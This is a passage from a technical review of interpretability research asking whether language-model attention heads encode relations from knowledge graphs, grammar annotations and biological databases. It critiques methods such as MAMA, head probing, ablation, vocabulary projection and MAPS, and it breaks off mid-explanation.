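The surviving triples still consist of words, and the mapping stage turns them into Wikidata entries. A concept linker based on a dictionary of names maps "Dylan" to Q392 and "songwriter" to Q753110. For relations, MAMA counts how often a phrase and a Wikidata property join the same pairs of entities. One of the authors then spent about a day checking the 15 top-ranked phrases for each property by hand and kept only the correct ones. In the example, "is" becomes P106, the property for occupation, and the finished triple is (Q392, P106, Q753110).

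This stage does not use the attention weights. The distinction between an "is" that states an occupation and any other "is" comes from Wikidata and from the person who checked the phrases, not from the attention pattern.

MAMA keeps the original words for any part of a triple that has no match. For example, both entities in (Dylan, signed, Albert Grossman) are known, but the mapping has no property for "signed".

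### How accurate the triples are

Wang and colleagues compared MAMA's mapped triples with two collections of known facts, TAC KBP and Wikidata. TAC KBP comes from a 2013 competition in which systems searched 3.9 million documents for facts about given entities. For the Wikidata comparison, they ran MAMA over the 6 million articles of the English Wikipedia and checked the results against 27.4 million Wikidata facts. Precision is the percentage of extracted triples that match a known fact, recall is the percentage of known facts that the method finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The main competing method, Stanford OpenIE, extracts triples by analysing a sentence's grammar.

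| Reference facts | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC KBP | Stanford OpenIE | 61.55 | 17.35 | 27.07 |
| TAC KBP | MAMA with BERT-large | 61.69 | 18.99 | 29.05 |
| TAC KBP | MAMA with GPT-2 XL | 62.69 | 19.47 | 29.72 |
| Wikidata | Stanford OpenIE | 23.32 | 13.09 | 16.77 |
| Wikidata | MAMA with BERT-large | 29.52 | 16.56 | 21.22 |
| Wikidata | MAMA with GPT-2 XL | 31.32 | 17.42 | 22.39 |

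MAMA's lead is modest on TAC KBP and larger on Wikidata. Wang and colleagues applied the same mapping to Stanford OpenIE's triples, so the hand-checked phrases do not explain the difference. But the filters and their tuned thresholds are part of MAMA's own search, so the comparison does not show how much of the lead comes from them and how much from the attention weights.

Larger models scored higher, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that they store more knowledge. On TAC KBP the effect is small. The smallest GPT-2 reached an F1 of 28.07, already above Stanford OpenIE, and a model 13 times its size scored only 1.65 points higher. Larger models might also score higher because they are better at analysing sentences.

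The triples that did not fit Wikidata's scheme were less reliable. Wang and colleagues checked those from 100 sampled documents by hand and found that 35.3% were true. Of the false ones, 45.5% had a wrong entity because spaCy had marked the wrong noun phrase. Another 9.1% came from errors in concept linking and 4.5% from gaps in the relation mapping. The remaining 41% or so, such as (Dylan, made, his breakthrough), had a bad relation phrase, which is the only part of the triple that the attention weights select.

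### Whether attention weights contain the knowledge

The model computes its attention weights anew for every sentence, and the sentence already states the fact to be extracted, though Wang and colleagues describe the weights as "the container of the knowledge" in the model. In "Dylan is a songwriter", spaCy supplies "Dylan" and "songwriter". The relation must be an unbroken run of the words between them, so it can only be "is", "a" or "is a". Picking one of these at random would often produce a usable triple.

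The attention weights matter more in longer sentences, because ten words between two entities contain 55 possible unbroken phrases. Even so, the search could succeed by following grammar, even if the model had not learned the fact, and some heads do match grammatical relations such as that between a verb and its object. Given "Dylan is a plumber", MAMA would probably return (Dylan, is, plumber), although a model is unlikely to have learned that fact.

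Garg, Roy and Sheth (2022), in *Can Language Models Capture Graph Semantics?*, point out that the search will also tend to predict relations where no triple exists, because the attention weights will still be substantial. Some word always receives the largest weight, however weak the connection. MAMA's score threshold removes some of these false relations, but a common grammatical pattern can also produce a high score.

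Three controls would help to separate stored knowledge from sentence structure:

- **Random weights.** Replace the attention weights with random numbers and keep the noun phrases, filters and mapping. The resulting score shows how much the rest of the method achieves without attention. Weights that simply decline with distance would also test for a preference for nearby words.
- **An untrained model.** Run the same architecture before it has learned anything. Any success must then come from its design, the positions of the words or the rest of the method.
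- **Invented facts.** Use sentences about fictional people, or false statements about real ones. A trained model can analyse their grammar but cannot have learned the facts.

Testing MAMA on invented facts would be the most informative control. Using random weights or an untrained model removes knowledge of both grammar and facts, so either loss could explain a lower score. If MAMA extracted invented facts as often as true ones, its success would not depend on stored knowledge. Wang and colleagues report none of these controls, and no later study appears to have run them on MAMA.

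Other methods have comparable controls. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) looks for relations in a head's learned parameters, and repeats the analysis with random matrices that have the same mean and spread. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of 1,200 trained heads counted as encoding a relation, compared with 5 of the random matrices. For Llama-3.1, none of the random matrices did. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of the words that express a relation by removing what they pass on to other positions. As a control, it removes an equal amount from randomly chosen words.

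A model's parameters, which stay the same from one sentence to the next, are a more plausible place for stored facts. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) examined the output-value parameters of each attention head in cases where a model had retrieved an attribute of a subject. In 30.2% of these cases for GPT-2 and 39.3% for GPT-J, at least one head's parameters linked the subject to that attribute. Such a link can exist regardless of the attention weight the subject receives. In the theoretical model of *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a simplified feed-forward network stores the facts, and attention only sets how much the subject and the relation count. The theory assumes this division and covers only a single layer, so it is not evidence about where full-sized models store facts.

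### What became of the attention search

MAMA's developers soon added a second model, trained to rank the triples that the attention search proposes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe the combined system, DeepEx, in *Zero-Shot Information Extraction as a Unified Text-to-Triple Translation*. They trained the ranker on 11 million triples paired with sentences from Wikipedia. They also extended the search to words outside the two entities, so that it could extract (Fisher, Born in, Glasgow) from a sentence beginning "Born in Glasgow, Fisher". Their tests on OIE2016, a standard dataset for extracting triples from sentences, show what each component contributed. Two of the tested versions include RnnOIE, an extraction system trained on labelled examples.

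| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full DeepEx | 72.3 |
| Attention search without the ranker | 38.8 |
| Attention search only between the two entities, with the ranker | 67.3 |
| RnnOIE's triples in place of the attention search, with the ranker | 66.0 |
| RnnOIE alone | 68.3 |

The attention search proposes many correct triples, but its scores don't separate them well from incorrect ones. Removing the ranker cuts the F1 by almost half. If the search covers only the words between the entities, as it does in MAMA, its advantage over RnnOIE's triples shrinks to 1.3 points. These results don't test stored knowledge, because every sentence in the dataset states the facts to be extracted.

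*IELM* (Wang, Liu and Song, 2022), a later paper by the same group, turned the search into a benchmark for language models and compared it with a wider range of extraction systems. GPT-2 XL again had the highest F1 scores on the two collections of knowledge-graph facts, with 29.7 on TAC KBP and 24.4 on Wikidata, against 27.1 and 21.3 for the best rivals. It did far worse than its rivals on two general datasets, scoring 22.7 against 54.0 on CaRB and 35.0 against 83.9 on Re-OIE2016. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this gap to most of the rivals having been trained on such datasets. MAMA's filter for common relations may also suit knowledge graphs, which record mostly common relations.

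*IELM* describes its results as a lower bound on what language models know. The results don't establish that bound, because the method extracts triples from the sentences it is given rather than from the model's memory.

The two papers describing the method also disagree on some details. Both report that averaging over heads works better than taking the largest weight, but the 2020 paper says this is because the average is more sensitive to the few tokens that receive intense attention, while the 2022 paper says it is because the average is less sensitive to them. Both also give the same breakdown of errors on Wikidata, including 33.1% due to wrong entities, but the 2020 paper attributes these errors to GPT-2 XL and the 2022 paper to BERT-large. Neither discrepancy affects the F1 scores, but the papers' explanations of those scores deserve some caution.

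By then the group was also training models specifically for such tasks. *DeepStruct* (2022), which appeared a few months before *IELM*, pretrains language models to predict structures such as triples.

Zuo, Yin and Childs (2021) adapted the search in *Patent-KG*, applying it to 457,815 engineering patents and using the average over the 12 heads in BERT's ninth layer. They chose that layer because earlier research had found heads there and in the preceding layers that match the grammatical relations they needed. In "the magnetic force provided levitates the shaft", the search works backwards from "the shaft" and has to choose between two verbs. The route through "levitates" scores 1.0257 (0.7761 + 0.2496) and the route through "provided" scores 0.5838 (0.0154 + 0.5684), so the search correctly selects "levitates".

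Zuo and colleagues search backwards, arguing that later words have taken in information from earlier ones but not the reverse. This is true of GPT-2 but not of BERT, which has no causal mask. Their patents date from 2016 to 2021 and BERT from 2018, so some of the inventions were probably new to the model. They did not compare older with newer patents, which would have come close to a test with invented facts. Their main accuracy figure, a recall of 0.9 on a list of engineering terms, measures how well spaCy found noun phrases, not how well attention selected relations.

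Garg and colleagues tried to recover a graph they had built into a model. They used hospital records to calculate how often diagnoses and procedures occur together, and made these probabilities the first layer's attention weights. They then trained the later layers to keep their attention weights close to the first layer's, and tried to rebuild the graph from the last layer's weights. They report that the result did not capture the meaning of the original graph. They attribute this to attention patterns having only weights, while the links in a knowledge graph have directions and types. The explanation is reasonable, but they give no figure for how much of the graph they recovered, and their model was small and trained on medical codes.

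No one appears to have repeated MAMA's search on a recent large model. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) uses attention for a different purpose, to detect unsupported answers. It gives a model part of a knowledge graph as input and measures, for each head and layer, how strongly the answer attends to the entities and relations. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models recall relations. It measures what each head adds to the model's running representation just before the second entity appears, which includes the effect of the output-value part that MAMA ignores.

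### Asking the model for the missing word

Researchers can test whether a model has stored a fact by leaving it out of the prompt and asking for it. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) popularised doing this with fill-in-the-blank sentences. Given "Dylan is a ___", the model has to supply "songwriter", whereas MAMA works from a sentence that already contains the word. A correct answer may still be a guess based on the wording of the question. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) strongly question whether such models are reliable stores of facts.

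Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi (2021), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction*, build graphs from these answers. They insert the model's most likely word into the blank and use a grammatical parser to turn the completed sentence into triples. They compare the graphs of different models by counting the changes needed to turn one into another. On sentences about birthplaces, the graph of a RoBERTa model trained for one pass through its data was 141.25 changes away from that of the standard, fully trained RoBERTa. After seven passes the distance was 121.5, while BERT's graph was 16.5 changes away.

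These distances measure how similar two models' answers are, not whether the answers are true. The graphs also depend on the parser. For one sentence about who paid for an advertisement, a standard parser extracted no triples, another extracted one, and the version adapted by Swamy and colleagues extracted two. The method does not use attention weights, so it can show that a model's answers changed but not which attention heads, if any, were involved.

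Roy, Palit and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains of facts in *Knowledge Graph Guided Semantic Evaluation of Language Models For User Trust*. They joined about 300,000 links from ConceptNet, WordNet and three other sources into paths, such as "volvo IsA car CapableOf slow_down". They then hid parts of each path and counted how often the correct token was among the model's five most likely predictions. They tested BERT and GPT-Neo models with between 0.1 and 6 billion parameters. Scores rose with size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. Repeated runs varied by about 5 points in either direction.

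Roy and colleagues present this as a test of what self-attention encodes, but they measure only the model's predictions, which depend on much more than attention weights. A model could therefore fail the test while attending to the right word, or pass it with attention weights that match nothing in the graph.

The scoring is also strict. In the Volvo path, only "car" counts, though "vehicle" would be a sensible answer. Some failures may come from the format, since the paths use the graph's notation, which looks little like ordinary text. Roy and colleagues conclude from these results that language models produce plausible language without attaching concept-level meaning to it, and that relying on the models alone for high-stakes decisions would be unsafe.

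That conclusion rests on models that were already small in 2023, and a plateau between 1 and 6 billion parameters is a poor guide to the much larger models that have replaced them. Nobody seems to have rerun the test on current models. In an example from *GraphMERT* (2025), several newer models had to complete a medical triple of the kind found in UMLS, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly. However, the example serves to motivate the paper's own system, and a single triple cannot establish a trend.

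## Do attention heads track the relations recorded in repositories?

MAMA averages the heads of a layer, so it cannot show whether any single head follows a particular relation. A more direct test examines each head separately, using pairs of words that people have annotated with a relation, such as an object and its verb. The head's accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the first word's largest attention weight is on the second word.

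Some heads attend mainly by position, so the usual baseline for each relation is the best fixed-position rule. One such rule for finding an object's verb is to choose the word two places before the object. This works for "prescribed a painkiller", but in "prescribed a strong painkiller" it selects "a".

### Grammatical relations and coreference in BERT

Clark and colleagues ran this test on all 144 heads of the smaller BERT, using *Wall Street Journal* articles annotated with grammatical relations. These are some of their results, in percent:

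| Relation | Best head | Best fixed position |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the drug") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Verb and particle ("give up") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The result for direct objects has lower accuracy than the one for particles, but it is much stronger evidence because position alone explains most of the particle score. No head does well on grammar as a whole.

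Clark and colleagues also tested coreference, where two phrases refer to the same thing, as "aspirin" and "the drug" might. One head linked a phrase to an earlier mention of the same thing 65% of the time. By comparison, picking the nearest other mention was right 27% of the time, picking the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time, and a set of hand-written rules was right 69% of the time. The head sometimes linked different words for the same thing, which is closer to what a knowledge repository records.

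In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) repeated the grammatical test on other texts with two larger models, BERT-large and RoBERTa, which have 384 heads each. They also tested a BERT-large with random weights, a control that MAMA lacked. For direct objects, the best head of the trained BERT-large reached 86.4%, against 40.5% for the best fixed-position rule and 12.9% for the best head of the random model. The match therefore comes from training rather than the architecture. For adjectives, the trained model beat the fixed-position rule by only about 5 points. Complete sentence diagrams built from single heads were barely better than linking each word to its neighbour.

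These findings about grammar are solid, but a head that matches a grammatical relation does not necessarily match a factual one, such as aspirin treating headaches.

### The best of many heads

Each figure for a "best head" comes from a search, and a search finds good scores even where there is nothing to find. Suppose an analyst has 50 annotated pairs, and a head unrelated to the relation hits 10% of them. Such a head gets 5 hits on average, but luck gives some heads more. If $p_k$ is the probability that one unrelated head gets at least $k$ hits, the probability that the best of 144 independent heads does so is

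$$1-(1-p_k)^{144}$$

For 10 hits, $p_k$ is about 0.025 and the result is 97%. For 11 hits, $p_k$ is about 0.009 and the result is 74%. The best head will typically score about 11 out of 50, or 22%, roughly twice the chance rate. On 50 new pairs, the same head's expected score would fall back to 5.

The best score expected by chance falls with more pairs and rises with more heads. With 1,000 pairs, the best of 144 unrelated heads scores about 12.5%. With 50 pairs and 9,216 heads, the number in GPT-3, the best scores about 29%. Real heads often resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of independent attempts, but the analyst adds attempts by also searching over relations, layers and thresholds. The remedy is again to test the chosen head on new pairs.

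Clark and colleagues do not mention using separate data to choose heads. Luck is not a plausible explanation for their 47-point lead over the baseline on direct objects, but it could easily explain their 0.2-point lead on nouns that modify other nouns. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that mistaking chance results for real ones is common in research on neural networks. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests.

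### Semantic roles from FrameNet

FrameNet is a repository of situations and their roles, such as the buyer, seller and goods in a commercial transaction. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested whether BERT's heads link the word that evokes a situation to the words that fill its roles. They selected 473 sentences of at most 12 tokens and left out those where the linked words were less than two tokens apart, so that attention to neighbouring words could not produce a match.

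For each of the 144 heads, Kovaleva and colleagues took the largest attention weight between the linked words in each sentence and averaged it over all the sentences. Two heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both gave "he" a high weight when computing their output for "agitated". The researchers call this limited evidence that some heads capture such relations.

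The evidence may be weaker than it seems. The criterion was that the two averages exceed the 99th percentile of the values for all heads. If those values are the 144 averages, one or two heads must exceed it whatever the data, since 1% of 144 is 1.44. The paper also does not compare the linked words with unlinked words in the same sentences. And "he" is both the grammatical subject of the sentence and the person who feels the emotion, so a head that follows grammar would give the same result.

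Kovaleva and colleagues then trained BERT further on seven standard language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They switched off one head at a time, by giving every token equal attention weight, and measured the change in accuracy. Switching off either of the two FrameNet heads did not lower accuracy on any task. Switching off certain other heads raised it by up to 1.2 percentage points, and switching off a whole layer raised it by 3.2 points on one task.

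The trained models evidently did not need these two FrameNet heads for these tasks, so it would have been wrong to explain the models' answers by pointing to them. The heads might still matter for a question that depends directly on roles, such as who was agitated. Another head may also have taken over when one was missing.

### Contacts and binding sites in proteins

The clearest matches between attention heads and a database come from protein models. Vig and colleagues compared five such models with databases of protein structure. Besides the contacts described earlier, they examined binding sites, the places where a protein attaches to other molecules. Only 4.8% of positions belong to a binding site, but in the model with the strongest pattern, 22 heads directed more than half of their strong attention weights to these sites.

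Attention to binding sites is harder to interpret than attention to contacts, because a head that favors binding sites can also favor other features. In one of the BERT models, the sixth head of layer 11 sent 49% of its strong weights to binding sites and 64% to positions that the cell chemically modifies after making the protein, which are 0.8% of all positions. The same head directed 83% of its attention to the amino acid cysteine, which makes up 1.3% of positions.

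An analyst could label this head "binding sites", "modified positions" or "cysteine". The first two are biological concepts, while the third is the protein equivalent of a particular word. To tell the labels apart, the analyst would compare the head's attention to cysteines outside binding sites with its attention to other amino acids inside those sites.

Vig and colleagues give some evidence that the models learned more than the identity of each amino acid. Biologists have a standard table of how readily one amino acid can replace another in a working protein. Amino acids that replace each other easily also tended to receive attention from the same heads, with a correlation of 0.73 in the same model. After the attention weights were randomly shuffled, the correlation was −0.02. This supports a claim about the model's heads as a group, but not about the label for any one head. Vig and colleagues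 describe all their results as associations and do not try to explain the models' predictions.

### From matching a relation to representing it

Clark and colleagues had a similarly modest aim. They count it as a finding when a head has learned a grammatical relation, even if the model does not always use that head. Explaining an output requires the stronger claim that the head represents the relation. To support that claim, the head's attention should depend on whether the relation holds, the relation should describe the pattern better than the alternatives, and the model should use the result.

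The standard test counts only words that have the relation, so it doesn't measure whether the head behaves differently when the relation is absent. If a text contains 50 direct objects and a head links 43 of them to their verbs, its accuracy is 86%. But if the head also links 130 other nouns to nearby verbs, only 43 of its 173 links, or about 25%, join an object to its verb. "This head finds direct objects" would then be a poor description, even though the accuracy figure is correct.

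A head must also attend to something when its relation is missing. In the head that matched direct objects best, words other than nouns mostly attended to separator tokens. Clark and colleagues exclude these tokens when they look for the strongest weight, so for most words the test would pick the largest of the small weights that remain. A relation can describe the head well for one word in twenty without explaining its attention for the rest.

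It is also common for several descriptions to fit the same head. One head in BERT was the best match for four relations: adjectives with nouns, nouns with other nouns, and two kinds of auxiliary verb with main verbs. For all four, the best positional rule was to pick the next word. The description "attends to the main word of the phrase that follows" would cover all of them, but it is not a relation in any repository. Newer research has not found one relation per head either. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), which studies how models store facts, has a separate category of "mixture heads" that attend to both a fact's subject and the words for its relation.

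### Generative models

The test needs a change for models that generate text, because their tokens cannot attend to later ones. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) takes the larger of the two weights between a pair of words, since the other is always zero. This version of the test no longer distinguishes the direction of a relation. It also compares weights from different rows of the attention pattern, and these tend to be larger for words near the start of a text, which have few others to attend to.

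Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied an adapted test to models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They scored each head by how often its strongest weight matched a grammatical relation, then ablated the heads one at a time and measured how well the model's word probabilities predicted the time people take to read each word. In small GPT-2 models with one or two layers, a head's match with grammar often correlated with the effect of removing it, in several cases above 0.5. In the larger Pythia models the correlation was close to zero or slightly negative, so the match was a poor guide to a head's effect on this outcome, although human reading times are a narrow measure of a model's behavior.

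A study of translation tested use more directly. English "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the noun it refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, studied this and similar choices in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. They distinguish three things that people may mean when they say that a head has the function of linking two words:

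- The head usually gives the link a high attention weight.
- The model needs the link, so accuracy falls when researchers force the weight down to 0.01.
- The link is beneficial, so accuracy rises when researchers force the weight up to 0.99.

Maka and colleagues focused on the last of these. They found that a head's average attention to a link did not necessarily correspond to a change in accuracy. Some heads also improved translation when forced to attend to several different links. They suggest that the models have redundant heads, so adding one more link to the right noun changes little. Forcing an attention weight to 0.99 may put a head in a state it never reaches by itself, so a gain shows what the head could contribute rather than what it normally does.

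Ablation results are also easier to interpret with a comparison. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) selected heads in Pythia models whose attention to a disambiguating word grew during training as the models got better at telling word senses apart. It then compared the effect of ablating these heads with the effect of ablating others in the same layer. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) sorted heads only by whether removing them lowered performance, raised it or left it unchanged. It found heads of all three kinds, so the surprising improvements Kovaleva and colleagues reported are not peculiar to BERT.

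None of these studies uses relations from a knowledge repository. The closest medical example is *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, which selects heads by their attention to annotated causes of disease. It claims only a statistical association and uses the heads to guide further training. Researchers who study repository relations in generative models now mostly measure something other than attention weights. For instance, *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used interventions to find heads that help Vicuna-33B answer that a car is a vehicle. Nobody appears to have matched the attention weights of individual heads in a current large language model with relations from WordNet, Wikidata or UMLS.

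### A biomedical test with genes

The most thorough recent comparison of attention weights with a biomedical database uses a model of cells instead of text. Geneformer is a BERT-style model that reads a cell as a list of genes, ordered by how active they are. Biologists have used the attention weights between genes as evidence that one gene regulates another. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared these weights with TRRUST, a database of which genes regulate which.

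The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring would give 0.5. Geneformer's 324 heads averaged 0.58 against TRRUST, and the top five scored between 0.70 and 0.75, so there was a match between attention and the recorded relations, strongest in the later layers.

Kendiukhov then asked whether the weights predict what happens when an experimenter suppresses a gene. To avoid the selection problem, the study fixed layer 13 in advance, because that layer had matched TRRUST best on separate data from brain tissue. The results for which other genes changed were:

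| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, layer 13 | 0.704 |
| Correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.703 |
| How much the other gene's activity varies between cells | 0.881 |

The last score does not depend on which gene the experimenter suppressed. Apparently, some genes change in response to almost anything, and knowing which ones is more useful than any information about pairs of genes. Kendiukhov combined simple facts about each gene into one predictor, which scored 0.895, and adding the attention weights did not improve it. The same happened in a second type of cell, even though attention weights clearly beat correlations there.

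This is the gene equivalent of a head that gives high weights to common medical words. Such a head will match many triples in a medical repository because those words occur in many triples, without distinguishing right pairs from wrong ones. It is unclear how much of the TRRUST match remains once such effects are removed. In one of Kendiukhov's analyses, 76% of it disappears, while in another, 97% remains.

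Kendiukhov also switched heads off. Switching off the 50 heads that best matched TRRUST left the score at 0.701, not significantly below the original 0.704. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the matching heads matter less than random ones, but the experiment may not be able to show this. The score is computed from attention weights, apparently those of layer 13, since the original score is the same as layer 13's. The heads that best match TRRUST tend to be in later layers, and switching off heads in later layers cannot affect layer 13. This would also explain why switching off all of layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged. The comparison with simple facts about genes does not have this problem and is the stronger result.

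### Training a classifier on attention weights

A relation might also be spread over several heads, so that none of them matches it well. To look for this, researchers train a probing classifier, a small model that predicts the relation from the attention weights of many heads. Clark and colleagues built one for grammar. It gives the probability that word $j$ depends grammatically on word $i$ as

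$$P(i\mid j)\propto\exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144}\left(w_k A^{(k)}_{ij}+u_k A^{(k)}_{ji}\right)\right)$$

where $A^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$ in head $k$. BERT stays unchanged, and training on annotated sentences sets only the numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$, which determine how much each head counts. A second version lets these numbers vary with the two words, using word vectors from a separate source called GloVe.

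| What the classifier uses | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Always the next word, with no classifier | 26 |
| Word vectors, and attention from a BERT with mostly random weights | 30 |
| Word vectors and distance, without attention | 58 |
| Attention only | 61 |
| Attention and word vectors | 77 |

The best single head got 34.5%, so combining heads helps a great deal. But the classifier learned which heads to combine from annotated sentences, and this result doesn't show that BERT combines them in the same way. The classifier can also learn grammar from the words, for instance that "the" belongs with a noun. A classifier that never used attention weights reached 58%, only 3 points less than the one that used only attention weights. The rise from 58% to 77% is better evidence that attention weights add information about grammar. The 30% for random attention is a less demanding comparison, because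 that classifier had no direct information about distance.

Later work does not always include such a comparison. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, trained the version with word vectors on InternLM2-1.8B, a generative model. This version found the correct word for 52% of tokens, but they compared that result only with random guessing, so words and distance alone might have done as well. The figure is not directly comparable with Clark and colleagues' 58%, because Ren, Guo and colleagues used different texts and trained on just 200 short sequences.

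The distance between related words is a particular concern. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that reconstruct grammar from a model's internal vectors instead of its attention weights. Accuracy differed greatly between relations, and the usual distance between the related words and the variety of words on one side of the relation predicted most of the difference. A classifier for "treats" could likewise succeed because drugs and diseases tend to appear close together in medical text, or because it learned which words name drugs.

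For WordNet relations, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) uses a design that guards against some of this. It takes 1,000 word pairs for each relation, such as "dog" and "animal", and adds 1,000 pairs that have no relation in WordNet. It too examines internal vectors rather than attention weights, and the two can give different results. In one of Vig and colleagues' protein models, classifiers showed information about contacts building up gradually in the vectors over many layers, but appearing in the attention weights only in the last one or two. So a relation may already be present in the model even if no attention weight reveals it.

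## What a head responds to and what it adds to the output

The tests so far compare relations with the query-key part of a head, which determines where the head attends. The output-value part can also follow a relation, but the attention pattern does not show this. In an example from Ren and colleagues, two heads may give "pen" the same attention weight, but a copying head raises the logit of "pen" while the other raises the logit of "writing", which is what a pen is used for.

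### Projecting a head's output onto the vocabulary

A language model's last step multiplies its final vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the list of logits. Each head adds its output to the model's running representation, so researchers can multiply that output by the same matrix to estimate how much the head adds directly to each logit. If $u_t$ is the row for token $t$, a head that attends from token $i$ to token $j$ adds

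$$c_{ij}(t)=A_{ij}\;u_t\cdot\left(W_O W_V\,x_j\right)$$

to the logit of $t$. Suppose two heads both give "pen" an attention weight of 0.6. For the first head, the part of the formula after $A_{ij}$ is 5 for "pen" and 0.5 for "writing". For the second head it is the other way round, and it is −1 for "drinking". Multiplying by 0.6 gives these contributions:

| Possible next token | Copying head | "Used for" head |
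|---|---|---|
| pen | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| writing | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| drinking | 0.0 | −0.6 |

This method, called vocabulary projection, gives only a head's direct effect on the output. Later layers may amplify, reverse or not use what the head adds. The method also treats the rescaling that most models apply before the unembedding step as a constant. It works poorly in early layers, where the vectors may not yet be in a form that the unembedding matrix can map to meaningful tokens.

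### Semantic induction heads

Elhage and colleagues used vocabulary projection to study induction heads. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises that token's logit. Ren and colleagues later looked for "semantic induction heads", which attend to the first entity of a triple and raise the logit of the second.

The experiment tested the 384 heads of InternLM2-1.8B on the 1,000 test samples of AGENDA, a dataset in which each paragraph comes with a knowledge graph of the relations it describes. The graphs use seven relations: Used-for, Part-of, Feature-of, Hyponym-of (a kind of), Evaluate-for, Compare and Conjunction.

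For each triple, Ren and colleagues check every position after both entities have appeared. A head qualifies at a position if its largest attention weight is on the first entity and is more than 2.2 times the next-largest weight. In the earlier aspirin example, the head would qualify, since its weight on "Aspirin" is about 2.7 times its weight on "treats". They chose 2.2 because larger ratios were rare, and thresholds of 2.0 and 2.5 selected similar heads in their grammatical test.

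They then project the head's output-value part onto the vocabulary and convert the result into probabilities. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the $k$-th distinct token in the text so far, and $\bar p$ the average of these probabilities. The relation index is

$$a=\frac{q_{\text{second entity}}}{\sum_k q_k},\qquad q_k=\max(0,\;p_k-\bar p)$$

Suppose the text so far has five distinct tokens. The second entity has a probability of 0.10, and the others have 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The average is 0.04, so only the tokens with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.06 are above it, by 0.06 and 0.02. The index is 0.06 divided by the sum of these differences, 0.08, which gives 0.75. A head's final index is the average over all qualifying positions and all triples with that relation.

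Ren and colleagues found that between 5 and 15 heads represented each of the seven relations. Some heads represented several relations, and some represented a relation in both directions. They conclude that the mapping between heads and human-defined relations is many-to-many.

The index does not measure the size of the effect. If all five probabilities in the example were a thousand times smaller, the index would still be 0.75, even though the head would barely favour any of these tokens. It also leaves out positions where the head does not qualify, so a high value does not mean that the head often behaves this way.

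Another problem is that the printed formula applies the output-value part to the vector of the current token, whereas Elhage and colleagues' equation applies it to the vector of the attended token. This may be only a notation error, but if the calculation followed the printed formula, the index does not measure what the head does with the first entity.

The largest limitation is that the results concern only relations stated in the text, not facts about the entities that the model learned in training. Entity names often have several tokens, so Ren and colleagues replaced every entity with a single capital letter. They also removed the most common function words. The model's input was therefore something like "D used G", without the words "pen" or "writing", so nothing it had learned about pens could help.

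Because letters stand for the entities, a head that raises every letter could also be mistaken for one that represents a relation. If a paragraph contains five letters and a head raises them all equally and no other tokens, its index would be 0.2 for every pair of entities, related or not. This would also explain why some heads seem to represent a relation in both directions. Comparing related letters with unrelated letters from the same paragraph would distinguish the two cases, but Ren and colleagues report a baseline only for a separate test of grammatical relations. In that test, the heads scored close to 0.3 for subjects and objects, against less than 0.1 when the target was always the tenth token.

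Ren and colleagues also trained a 20-layer model from scratch to see when such heads appear. Some heads' indexes began to rise after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, around when the model became able to work out the rule behind a set of examples in its prompt. They infer that the heads play a crucial role in this ability. However, they did not switch off any heads, and the timing alone does not show that the heads cause the ability.

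### Reading relations from a head's parameters

A different method tests relations between real words and does not need to run the model. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Amit Elhelo and Mor Geva call it MAPS. It computes what a head would add to every logit if it attended fully to a given token, and does this for every token in the vocabulary:

$$M=E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

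$E$ holds each token's initial vector, $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $M$ is a table with 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns. The row for "France" shows which tokens the head promotes when it attends to "France".

To score a relation, MAPS takes a list of word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and counts how often the second word is among the highest entries in the first word's row:

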